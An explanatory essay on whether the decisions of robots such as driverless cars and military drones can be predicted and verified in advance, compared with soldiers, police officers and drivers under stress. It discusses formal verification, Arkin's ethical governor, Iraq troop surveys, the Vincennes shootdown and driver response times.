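# Predicting and verifying what robots do in dangerous situations, compared with people under stress

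## What it means to predict and verify a robot's decisions

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses a program to choose an action, and physically carries it out. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and the arms that weld car bodies in factories are all robots. A welding arm stands behind a fence and engineers control everything that comes near it, so they can work out all of its behaviour beforehand. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) calls such a machine automated, and keeps the word "autonomous" for machines that make their own decisions in complex and unpredictable surroundings. According to the paper, people need autonomous machines where circumstances are unpredictable and too varied to program a response to each one. People most want to know in advance how a robot will behave in danger, but this is hard to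 predict for autonomous robots because they are built for situations that people could not list.

In 2015 several researchers discussed whether people should be able to predict and verify a robot's decisions. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who was designing software to stop military robots from making unlawful strikes, thought it reckless to send a robot on a mission and let it work out its ethical rules on the way. He thought its commanders should know beforehand whether it would save a soldier or pursue an enemy if it had to choose. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, wanted to go further and prove the reasons for a robot's actions, partly because he expected people to fear machines whose behaviour they could not be sure of. Jerry Kaplan, who taught the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) at Stanford, was doubtful. He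 said that people often do not know how to write the explicit rules down, and that the rules are "necessarily incomplete". A small laboratory robot had already shown this weakness when it hesitated because two other robots needed rescue at once. Kaplan had no more faith in robots that learn their principles from examples, because nobody can tell why the program arrived at one rule and not another.

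### The argument for trusting the robot

Arkin's and Fisher's hopes feed a more general argument for giving dangerous tasks to robots. It has three premises:

1. Engineers can establish, before deployment, what a robot will do in a dangerous situation.
2. Nobody can establish in advance what a person will do under stress, that is, when the person must act under threat, time pressure, fatigue or surprise.
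3. Other things equal, people should trust the task to the agent whose conduct they can establish in advance.

The premises about robots and people are factual claims that evidence can support or undermine, while the premise about trust is a value judgment. One reason for it is that if engineers can foresee that a car will do something dangerous, they can repair it or keep it off certain roads before it hurts anyone. We often learn of a person's fault from the accident it causes. In *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, Alaieri and Vellino defend a similar premise. They argue that people will trust robots with decisions about safety and life only after repeated good experiences with them, and only if people can predict the decisions and get an explanation afterwards.

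The argument applies only when other things are equal, so it does not support a robot that is easier to predict than a human driver but kills more people.

A less obvious weakness is the word "establish", which can mean either proving a limit on behavior or predicting a single act. Suppose engineers prove that a certain car never exceeds 50 km/h in town, while nobody can say whether a certain frightened driver will brake or swerve. The car may still be no more predictable than the driver, since it may be just as hard to say whether the car will brake or swerve. A fair comparison has to use the same standard for both, either a limit on their behavior or a prediction of a particular act.

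### Single acts, rates and limits

A prediction may concern a single act, such as whether the car will brake, swerve or do both when a child steps out as it passes a row of parked vans. An insurer may need only a rate over many cases, such as how often cars of this type hit someone in a year of city driving. A regulator may ask for a limit that the car never crosses, for instance that it never enters a zebra crossing while someone is on it.

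A little notation makes the difference exact. Write *a(s)* for the action that the car takes in situation *s*.

- To predict a single act is to state *a(s)* for one given *s*.
- To predict a rate is to state the probability that *a(s)* leads to harm when situations turn up with the frequencies of some distribution *D*, such as a year of traffic in one city.
- To establish a limit is to show that for every *s* in some set *S*, *a(s)* lies outside a set of forbidden actions.

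Knowing one of these is not enough to work out the others. A rate of one collision per million hours can't be used to predict the hour of the collision, and it holds only for *D*, so the same car has a different rate in snow. A limit covers every case in *S* and none outside it. It also doesn't determine which of the permitted actions the car will take, and even a car that never moves would satisfy almost any safety limit.

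Papers differ on which of these to call predictability. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which the International Committee of the Red Cross submitted to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, defines reliability as how often a system fails and predictability as how it will perform in a particular circumstance. By that definition, a collision rate measures reliability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as how far people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety, so a good forecast of the collision rate would count. Either definition is workable, but a low collision rate does not show what the car will do when the child steps out.

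The difference between predicting rates and predicting single acts also matters for blame. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) describe a paradox of "known unknowns" in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). It may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a harm if nobody could have anticipated the particular technical fault behind it. Yet all autonomous systems fail sometimes, so people have grounds to expect some harm, even if they cannot tell when or how it will happen. Similarly, road statistics can be used to forecast how many drivers will crash next year, but not which ones.

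ICRC distinguishes predictability in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from predictability in a broad sense, knowing the outcome. An engineer who has read every line of a braking program knows the process, but whether the car stops in time also depends on wet leaves on the road and where a child steps next. On ICRC's account, every autonomous system is unpredictable to some degree in the broad sense because its environment triggers its actions. Machine learning adds unpredictability in the narrow sense. As a remedy, ICRC considers restricting the task, the surroundings, the operating time and the area, which makes the consequences easier to foresee without changing the program.

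A related distinction is between technical and operational predictability, which UNIDIR (2021) covered at an event held alongside the weapons talks. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for UNIDIR, had examined what "predictable" means for military AI. Technical predictability is whether a system keeps performing as well as it did in tests. Operational predictability is whether people where the system is used can anticipate its particular actions. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten thousand both on the test track and in the city is technically predictable. But a traffic officer may still be unable to tell whether the car carrying it will stop for a man standing at the kerb with his phone, because its designers left that case for the car to decide on the spot.

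Spazian and colleagues argue that predictability depends on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system, so it is not a fixed or universally measurable quality. An engineer with a simulator and a day to work may be able to predict a self-driving car's action even when it baffles the pedestrian in front of the car. A claim that a robot is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who can predict the robot's behavior and in what surroundings.

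### Determinism, explanation and correctness

A program is deterministic if the same input always yields the same output. *Predictability*, a text on real-time computing (the design of software that must act on time), criticizes people in the field for often treating "deterministic" and "predictable" as synonyms. Something is predictable to the extent that people can know it in advance, and the text treats determinism as the highest degree of predictability.

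Determinism, as programmers use the word, may not make a robot predictable. A trained neural network is normally deterministic, but people usually can't tell what it will output for a new camera image without running it, and on a real street the camera hardly ever delivers exactly the same image twice. A delivery robot that chooses at random between two equally good routes is not deterministic, yet its owner can forecast quite accurately how often it will take each one. Alaieri and Vellino require robots to apply ethical principles in a way that is both deterministic and predictable. Of the two, predictability helps the person who has to rely on the robot, while determinism is useful mainly because it lets engineers repeat a test and get the same result.

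People can explain a robot's decision after the fact even if nobody predicted it. For example, investigators may learn from a car's log that it crashed because low sun had blinded its camera. People can also predict a decision they can't explain, as when a test driver who has seen a car brake for plastic bags fifty times expects it to brake for the next one.

A thought experiment by Alaieri and Vellino shows why people still want explanations. A robot faces a complicated choice between harms, computes all the consequences and picks the morally best option. A human observer with less computing power may not see that it was the best, and may conclude that the robot acted wrongly. Without an explanation, the observer has no grounds for trust, even though the robot made no mistake. This is a good reason to want explanations, but it doesn't address whether anyone could have predicted the robot's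 choice, and the argument for trusting robots depends on that.

Predictability is also different from correctness. A car that always brakes a second too late is highly predictable but should not be on the road. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and they apply it to correct and incorrect outcomes alike. They add that even if designers made no errors, a system in use may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen at deployment. A car that obeys a rule to keep clear of every obstacle, for instance, might stop across the path of an ambulance.

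### From "stop for pedestrians" to a verified car

"The car must stop for pedestrians" is too vague to check a car against. Someone first has to turn it into a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. Leahy and colleagues give a more precise example, in which a system that sees a pedestrian should stop at least ten feet (about three metres) away. Even this is not exact enough, as some arithmetic shows.

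A car at speed *v* that takes time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *b* travels a distance of *vt + v²/2b* before it stops. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and firm braking on a dry road at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels about 7 metres before the brakes act and about 14 while they do. With the three-metre gap, it can meet the requirement only if the sensors detect the person at least 24 metres away. At 30 km/h, this distance falls to about 12 metres.

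No car can satisfy a specification that requires it to stop for every pedestrian at every distance. Engineers can either make the car slow down wherever someone might step out unseen, or write an exception for people who appear too close. If they write the exception, they still have to decide what the car should do in that case, which is the dangerous one. Leahy and colleagues find that engineers have tools for expressing desired behaviour, but that there is less work on what counts as reasonable behaviour once the desired behaviour has become impossible. When a human has to decide, others expect something "reasonable", but Leahy and colleagues consider it very difficult to turn that expectation into requirements for a machine.

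Verification is the check that a system meets its specification. For the stopping car, engineers have several ways to do it.

Engineers test the car by running it, or a simulation of it, and observing what it does. For example, they push a dummy into the road at various distances, in rain and at dusk, and measure where the car stops. Each run covers one situation, and Leahy and colleagues hold that autonomous systems meet too wide a variety of situations to test them all.

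Formal verification replaces test runs with mathematical proof or exhaustive search. In model checking, a main form of it, a program explores every possible run of a model of the system and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Suppose the part of a car that decides when to brake receives only three facts: whether the sensors report a person ahead, whether that person is near, at middle distance or far, and whether the car's speed is low, medium or high. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible inputs. A computer can check every sequence of these inputs that the model allows and either report that the car always brakes for a reported person who is near, or produce a sequence in which it does not. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues consider such methods necessary for robots because testing and simulation alone cannot ensure correct behavior (*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous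 Robotic Systems*, 2019).

Such a result applies only to what the model includes. The search began from "the sensors report a person", so if the camera misses the child, the car may behave exactly as the proof guarantees and still hit the child. A claim about the whole car has to cover how it perceives a person, what it decides and how the brakes carry out the decision. Leahy and colleagues think engineers may be able to verify any one of these levels, but that combining the results into a claim about the car's behaviour is the hard part.

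Rates pose a similar problem. An example from the same paper is a safety requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. To check this directly, a company would have to put unverified cars on the road for a long time and count the accidents. Engineers instead derive requirements for the parts, such as how often the sensor may miss a person and how quickly the brakes must respond. Together, these should achieve the overall rate, but someone then has to show that the derivation is correct and leaves nothing out.

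Validation means checking whether the system and its specification do what people need in real use. For example, the specification might define a pedestrian as an upright person between 80 centimetres and two metres tall. The car might pass every test and proof against that definition, then fail to stop for someone lying in the road after an earlier crash. Verification would have succeeded but validation would have failed, because the fault was in the specification. Further proofs against the same specification would not have revealed it.

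All these checks apply only within the robot's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. For a driving system, these can include the area, the weather, the time of day and the type of road. The stopping car's domain might be mapped city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h and no snow. When snow starts to fall, the evidence from these checks no longer covers normal driving, and the car should switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as pulling over.

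A situation can fall within the domain even if nobody foresaw it. A person in a carnival costume crossing a mapped street on a dry afternoon is well inside the domain, even if the designers, tests and training data never included anyone dressed that way. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can distinguish a robot that has left its operating conditions from one whose own model misrepresents those conditions. The snow takes the car outside its operating conditions, while the costume is more like a case of misrepresentation, which is harder to notice from inside the car.

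Because of difficulties like these, "established before deployment" rarely means certain. The University of York's *Pyramid of Predictability* describes an ideal in which engineers verify and validate every change to a system under all conditions, and reports that regulators have had to retreat from it because it is unachievable for complex software. Regulators instead try to set a threshold of acceptable risk that industry can realistically meet. This concession matters to the argument about trust, because a regulator who accepts a level of risk is relying on a judgment about rates, with some limits attached, rather than on knowledge of every act.

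### Hand-written rules and learned controllers

How much engineers can establish about a robot's decisions depends heavily on where its behaviour comes from. Alaieri and Vellino adopt a distinction between top-down and bottom-up design. In top-down design, programmers decide what the right behaviour is and write it as explicit rules, such as braking if a person is in the lane and closer than the stopping distance. In bottom-up design, the robot learns its behaviour through trial and error or from examples of situations paired with the right response. A controller built this way is called a learned controller. Mixed designs keep some fixed principles and use training for the rest.

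An engineer can read the braking rule and work out what it implies for an untested case, but can learn very little from reading the millions of numerical weights that may make up a learned controller. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) gives the usual reasons for concern, which are that small changes in the input can produce wildly different outputs and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee the behaviour. The paper also contrasts learned models with "deterministic software", which is slightly inaccurate, since a network with fixed weights is usually deterministic too. Engineers lack a reliable way to reason from the cases already tested to the next one. The US Department of Defense's guide to developmental testing, *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), likewise lists as a challenge that black-box or AI components lead to unknown performance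 in untested scenarios.

Some learned controllers are even harder to predict and verify because they keep learning after deployment, so their behavior can change after engineers have checked it. Alaieri and Vellino cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter and that adapted its wording to what users sent it. Users soon got it to produce sexist and racist remarks that its programmers had not predicted. Tay was not a robot, but a car that adjusted its driving to the traffic around it would raise the same difficulty. Freezing the weights before release prevents this problem, but the controller remains opaque.

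A purely rule-based robot is hardly practical on an open street. The braking rule contains the word "person", and no programmer has managed to specify by hand, in terms of pixels, everything a person can look like. Robotaxis therefore use trained networks to recognise what is around them. Networks also do much of the predicting and planning, though the share differs between companies, and engineers commonly put hand-written limits around them. General-purpose robots, such as those trained to fold laundry or fetch objects, tend to rely more on learning. In many recent designs, one network turns camera images and a verbal instruction into arm movements.

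Kaplan's two complaints, that written rules leave gaps and that nobody can see why a program learned what it learned, then apply to different parts of the same car. The parts also fail differently. When no written rule fits, a program stops or falls back on a default, and an engineer who looks for the gap has some chance of finding it beforehand. A trained network produces an output for any image, including images unlike its training data, and often nothing in the output shows that it is a guess. The premise that engineers can establish a robot's conduct in advance may therefore hold for the car's braking rule but not for the network that labels something a "person".

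## Soldiers under stress and the proposal for rule-bound weapons

Soldiers are a good first test of the premise about people because they act under fire and their armies give them written rules about whom they may shoot. Arkin also based much of his case for military robots on evidence of how badly soldiers sometimes behave.

### A survey of troops in Iraq

In 2006 a team of mental health specialists surveyed American troops in Iraq for the army's Surgeon General. Earlier teams had done similar surveys, but this was the first to include questions about battlefield ethics. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a later Department of Defense report to Congress, places the work between 28 August and 3 October. The Sun Journal reported a sample of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. According to HuffPost, officials said they had chosen the units with the most combat exposure, so the answers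 come from troops under unusual strain and may not hold for the whole force.

The results appear in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Arkin reproduces a dozen of them in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. The figures on torture come from the Sun Journal and the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

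| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Torture should be allowed to get important information | 36% | 39% |
| I would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 55% | 40% |
| I would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
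| I faced ethical situations in which I did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said that they had mistreated noncombatants, meaning that they had stolen from them, damaged property needlessly, or hit or kicked them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels. The ratio was similar for troops who had seen a lot of combat and for those who screened positive for a mental health problem. Many troops probably belonged to more than one of these groups, so the comparisons do not show which of the three factors matters most.

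The published figures are not entirely consistent. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* that 44% of the soldiers in the same survey would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's list implies 55%. They also report that 13% of soldiers had damaged property unnecessarily, which is more than the 10% given for all kinds of mistreatment combined. Neither text explains the differences, so it is safer to treat the percentages as approximate.

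A bigger problem is that most of the questions were about attitudes. A marine who says he would not report a friend is predicting what he would do, and he may act differently in a real case. Someone who disagrees that noncombatants deserve respect may still never harm one. The questions about past conduct are more relevant, but they ask people to admit to offences, so the true rate could well be higher. The survey also counted people who had mistreated someone at least once, but not how often they had the opportunity and held back.

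Major General Gale Pollock, the acting surgeon general, emphasized the difference between the troops' attitudes and their conduct. According to Wood, she told reporters that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them and did not mistreat anyone. But in her own survey, about one in ten respondents said they had mistreated someone.

### How predictable the soldiers were

The survey is usually cited as evidence that soldiers behave badly, but the argument for robots depends on a different claim, that soldiers are unpredictable. A repeat of the survey in 2007 allows a rough check of that claim. Warner and colleagues compared the answers of 2,195 soldiers from that year with those from 2006. The share who had needlessly damaged property went from 13% to 14%, and the share who had hit or kicked a noncombatant stayed at 6%. The share who would report a killing or injury fell from 44% to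 41%. A forecast based on the 2006 figures would have been within four percentage points of the 2007 result on every question in the comparison.

The rate of misconduct among stressed soldiers can be fairly stable, and it also varies with known causes. Arkin cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which 8% of the men in light combat, a third of those in moderate combat, and all of those in heavy combat had seen atrocities or had taken part in killing noncombatants. The study counts witnesses together with perpetrators, so it is a poor measure of guilt, but the share rises steeply with the intensity of combat.

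Individual acts are harder to predict. Suppose that half of the troops are angry and that angry soldiers are twice as likely to mistreat someone. If the overall rate is 10%, the rate is about 7% among calm soldiers and 13% among angry ones. The best forecast, even for an angry soldier, is that he will report no mistreatment, and that forecast will be wrong about one time in eight.

Better measurements of individual soldiers improve predictions of their conduct only a little. In *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War*, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) related soldiers' reports of unethical conduct to several traits and experiences. Aggression had the largest standardised coefficient they highlight, at 0.30, so a soldier who scores one standard deviation higher on aggression scores about 0.3 standard deviations higher on unethical conduct, with the other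 measured factors held equal. The coefficients were 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and only 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). If 0.30 were a simple correlation, aggression would account for about 9% of the variation between soldiers. An officer who knew these scores could identify a riskier group, but could not predict which of its members would kick someone on a particular day.

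The army can also reduce misconduct through training. After the 2007 survey, a general in Iraq ordered ethics training for every soldier under his command. Officers taught their own subordinates in 60- to 90-minute sessions, using clips from war films to start discussions. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers of one brigade surveyed before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it. The share who reported needless property damage fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

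Some of this improvement may be in the soldiers' answers rather than their conduct, since their own leaders had just told them which answers were right. The study also had no untrained group to compare over the same months, so a change in the fighting could explain part of the improvement. Still, the premise about people holds in its strongest form only if the training was nearly worthless. Warner and colleagues also found that frequent and intense combat was the strongest predictor of unethical conduct, and that PTSD did not predict it after they accounted for combat. Commanders have some control over combat exposure, much as an engineer restricts where a robot may operate.

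No survey or training course can establish that a particular platoon will never harm a prisoner, no matter what the platoon goes through. The evidence supports the premise about people if that premise means that we cannot prove limits on their conduct.

### The airliner and the *Vincennes*

Stress can also change what people believe they are seeing. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter diving towards them. The captain ordered two missiles fired at it, and all 290 people on board died about seven minutes after take-off.

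The navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the recordings from the ship's combat system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had announced a descent and one had reported a military code. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major part. Once the crew expected an attack, some of them interpreted new information to fit that expectation, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* had tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. His ship wasn't in the gunfight, but his different judgement illustrates how hard it would have been to predict the decision to fire from the aircraft's behaviour alone.

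Arkin uses this case to argue that robots need not suffer from scenario fulfillment. But Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway pointed out in the 1990s that the combat system had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a distant American military aircraft that was descending. Someone who asked about the old number could have received information about the military aircraft instead of the airliner. On that account, part of the fault lay in how a machine labelled its data, and a fully automatic weapon that mixed up the tracks would have gone wrong too.

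A program can also give too little weight to evidence against its first estimate. Tracking software commonly combines each new reading with an estimate based on earlier ones, and if engineers weight the old estimate too heavily, the software will be slow to register that an aircraft is climbing. But engineers can replay the recording, find the fault and correct it in every copy of the program, which they can't do with a frightened crew.

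### Police officers under fire

The *Vincennes* is a single case, and investigators had to reconstruct the crew's state of mind afterwards. Experiments can vary the threat while holding the rest constant. In 2012 Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans, who study movement and performance in Amsterdam, published a test with 36 police officers. Each officer stood with a training weapon in front of a video screen, where suspects either pointed a gun or surrendered, and had to decide at once whether to shoot. The officers did the test with and without the threat of a small cannon near the screen that could shoot painful plastic bullets at them.

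With the cannon switched on, officers shot more often at suspects who were surrendering, and they fired sooner and less accurately. The researchers recorded where the officers looked and found no change that would explain the extra mistakes. They think anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see and less on what was in front of them. This explanation resembles the inquiry's account of the *Vincennes*.

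A bullet that stings is a milder threat than a real gunfight, and officers in a laboratory know that nobody will die. The effect in the street could be larger, or experience could reduce it. But the experiment weakens the premise about people in one respect, because the errors went in a consistent direction. Anxiety made the officers more likely to shoot, so a police force can expect more wrongful shots under threat and train for that. As with the soldiers in Iraq, the researchers could predict how the rate would change, but not which officer would shoot which suspect.

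### Marshall's soldiers who did not fire

Arkin's survey of human failings also covers soldiers who do not fire at all. S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who became an army historian, famously claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that most American infantrymen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy. In Arkin's version, 80% of the men had the opportunity to fire at enemy positions during an engagement but only 15% did, and this share did not vary with experience, terrain or the accuracy of enemy fire.

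The data behind this claim are very doubtful. Arkin describes them as interviews with 400 men, but Marshall wrote of group interviews with about 400 infantry companies, and he gave other numbers of companies in later years. The historian Roger Spiller examined the case in 1988 and found no sign in Marshall's surviving notebooks that he had ever counted who fired. An officer who had accompanied Marshall to many interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen later read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed during the war and found little evidence of soldiers who refused to fire. Those officers were describing their men from memory, so their answers are imprecise too, but the questionnaires survive as a record.

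Marshall's figure should therefore not count in the comparison with robots. It would also have been odd evidence for Arkin's case. If five soldiers in six really did hold their fire whatever the conditions, the overall rate of firing would be quite predictable, and their not firing would save many lives on the other side.

### Arkin's inference

Arkin argues that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly, and that this would save civilians. Several of his reasons concern stress. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure of a target, where a soldier might shoot first. Designers can leave out fear and anger, as well as the motives he lists for killing civilians, such as revenge and the desire for power. Robots may also have better sensors, and they can combine information from more sources faster than a person can. A robot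 working alongside soldiers could also watch them and report violations, and its presence alone might restrain them.

The survey gives some support to the point about revenge, since anger and the loss of a team member were both associated with more violations. A robot without anger cannot commit violations out of anger, but it won't necessarily commit fewer in total, because it may make errors that soldiers rarely make, such as mistaking a farmer's tool for a rifle in a certain light. To reach his conclusion, Arkin would need the robot's error rate under the same conditions, which nobody had. He admits that it is too early to tell whether the venture will succeed.

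Some of the motives on his list belong more to commanders than to the soldiers who fire. Leaders may order the killing of civilians to gain a strategic advantage or to frighten a population into obedience. A robot without these aims can still carry out the order unless a built-in constraint prevents it from firing.

### The ethical governor

Arkin's group designed a component to do this and called it the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how it works:

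1. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an action. In the simulations, its default was to attack any enemy target that it had identified.
2. The governor turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into logical statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is close to a medical facility".
3. It retrieves the constraints that apply. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. Obligations to attack come from the rules of engagement only.
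4. It checks the prohibitions first. If the proposed attack would violate even one of them, the governor refuses permission.
5. It then checks whether at least one obligation requires the attack. If none does, the robot holds its fire.
6. If an attack is still possible, the governor searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little harm to civilians. If it cannot find a proportionate one, the robot does not attack.

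When the governor refuses a command, it blocks that command from reaching the weapon and notifies the planning software and the human operator of the constraint that caused the refusal.

The permission test fits into one line. Write *T(s)* for "the target in situation *s* is identified with enough certainty", *F₁* to *Fₙ* for the prohibitions, *O₁* to *Oₘ* for the obligations and *P(s)* for "a proportionate attack exists". Given that a human has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility, and that there is a military need, the robot may attack in *s* only if

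*T(s)* and not *F₁(s)* and … and not *Fₙ(s)* and (*O₁(s)* or … or *Oₘ(s)*) and *P(s)*.

Like the braking rule, this sets a limit that engineers can apply to untested cases, which no one can do with a soldier. This limit is the best evidence in Arkin's work for the claim that a robot's conduct can be established in advance.

### What the simulations took for granted

Arkin and colleagues tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft flies a fixed route with permission to attack enemy soldiers inside marked zones. It finds a group of them at a funeral in one of these zones. The control software proposes an attack, but the governor vetoes it and informs the commander, because the program treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark and one of the prohibitions protects such landmarks. In other runs, the researchers moved the aircraft and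 the attack zone relative to hospitals and homes, and the governor calculated when a strike was permissible.

The logic worked as its designers intended, but the program was given the answers to most of the hard questions in advance. These included the borders of the attack zone, the level of military need, a rule that a cemetery counts as a landmark, and the judgment that the people at the graveside were enemy fighters. Arkin and colleagues say that they assume accurate target recognition with a reliable measure of uncertainty, and that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. The scenario therefore tests whether the robot follows its rules when given the correct facts, but not whether a real aircraft would tell fighters from mourners.

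The researchers modelled the funeral loosely on a real event. In 2006, American officers in Afghanistan saw a large group of suspected Taliban at a cemetery and decided not to bomb them because of their rules of engagement. The simulated robot did what people had already done. The officers were watching a video feed and were not under fire, so their decision is limited evidence about how people act under stress, but it is an example of rules restraining people as well as robots.

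In another scenario by the same group, the supplied facts are wrong. An unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that no civilians will die. Ground troops then find that the bomb killed two noncombatants, and the helicopter's sensors show that it also badly damaged a nearby civilian building. The checks had all favoured the attack because they relied on the estimate. A proof about the governor would not have covered this error, just as a proof about a car does not cover a camera that misses the child.

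### Objections and replies

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, has for years raised the problem of telling civilians from combatants, which he argues goes beyond cameras and software. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, so a programmer has no positive description to encode. In a war against insurgents without uniforms, a soldier often has to judge a person's intentions from the situation. A man who runs towards a checkpoint may be attacking it or fleeing from someone else.

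Arkin answers that machines should eventually surpass people at this, because they can carry more kinds of sensors and process data from many others. In his design, the governor also blocks any attack while certainty is below a threshold, and the robot can move around or come closer to learn more without risking a human life on its own side.

The robot's ability to wait is a real advantage over a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. But the certainty threshold works only if the robot's certainty is low when it is wrong, and training a network does not guarantee that. More sensors will help the robot find a rifle under a coat, but they will help less in working out why a man is running. Even if recognition were perfect, the legal tests for autonomous weapons would raise further questions.

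Another objection is that emotion prevents crimes as well as causing them. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that compassion makes soldiers reluctant to kill, and that a robot would lack this check. Arkin and colleagues concede that their design has no model of compassion. They reply that the laws of war already contain much of it, in the protection of civilians and the wounded, so a robot that strictly obeys those laws will in effect behave compassionately.

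The reply covers only what the law requires. Soldiers sometimes spare an enemy they could lawfully kill, for example because he is half dressed and clearly not expecting a fight. The governor might not fire at him either, since it fires only when a rule of engagement obliges it to. But his being half dressed would not affect whether it fired unless a designer had anticipated such a case and written it into the rules.

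The group did build a substitute for one emotion, guilt. By this they mean a number in the software, and they say explicitly that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, a component called the ethical adaptor compares the damage with the earlier estimate. In simplified form, it adds

*guilt = a(β − θ)*

to a running total, where *β* is a weighted count of casualties and excess damage, *θ* is a threshold set before the mission, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1. As the total rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, the most destructive ones first, and at the maximum it can only observe. The helicopter in the second scenario had such a component. It begins to restrain the robot only after an attack has gone wrong, though, and the designers chose the weights arbitrarily, as they say themselves. They also make *a* smaller for more important missions, so the same number of dead civilians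 restrains the robot less when its commanders want the target more.

The last objection is that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order. At My Lai in 1968, where American troops murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, the pilot Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter between the soldiers and a group of survivors and got the survivors out. Arkin can answer that the governor is built to refuse every time its constraints require it, while many of the troops in the 2006 survey would not commit to reporting a killing. This comparison is fair when an order violates a constraint. But people write the constraints, draw the attack zones and set the level of military need, and they may be the ones who want the unlawful attack. Arkin and colleagues would also consider letting operators override the guilt restriction if the operators accept responsibility and a later review.

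If an unlawful order needs twenty soldiers to carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real soldiers are not independent, because they share the same losses and put pressure on each other, and most of the soldiers at My Lai went along. Twenty robots with the same constraint set are even less independent, because anyone who edits that set changes how all twenty respond to the order, whether the edit adds or removes a protection for civilians.

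## Drivers in the last seconds before a crash

Almost every driver has had to brake or swerve in a hurry, whereas few people have had to make decisions under fire. Researchers can stage a driving emergency in a simulator and repeat it almost exactly for dozens of people, which allows a closer test of the premise that nobody can establish in advance what a person will do under stress. Makers of driverless cars also need to know what people do in the last seconds before a crash, because they want to show that their cars would have done better.

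### Why there is no single response time

Response time is the interval between when a hazard appears and when the driver first reacts, usually by braking or steering. The psychologist Marc Green reviewed the measurements in 2000 and found that response time depended most on what the driver expected. Drivers who know that a signal is coming brake about 0.7 seconds after it. Drivers take about 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds if something suddenly enters the road. At 50 km/h, a car travels 11 metres further in 1.5 seconds than in 0.7 seconds.

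Drivers also differ in how quickly they react. In 1986 Paul Olson and Michael Sivak put a piece of foam rubber just beyond the crest of a hill and timed 64 drivers who came upon it. About 95% reacted within 1.6 seconds.

Drivers generally react faster in more urgent situations. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of experiments in which a car ahead braked. The average response time rose roughly linearly with the time gap between the two cars. This is partly because drivers judge another car's approach largely from how fast its image grows, which psychologists call looming. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, with the gap closing at speed *v*, the image grows at about *wv/d²* radians per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and the gap closes at 2 metres per second, the rate is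 0.009 at a distance of 20 metres and 0.001 at 60 metres. Researchers often put the slowest growth that drivers notice at about 0.003, so the driver 60 metres back can't yet see that the gap is closing.

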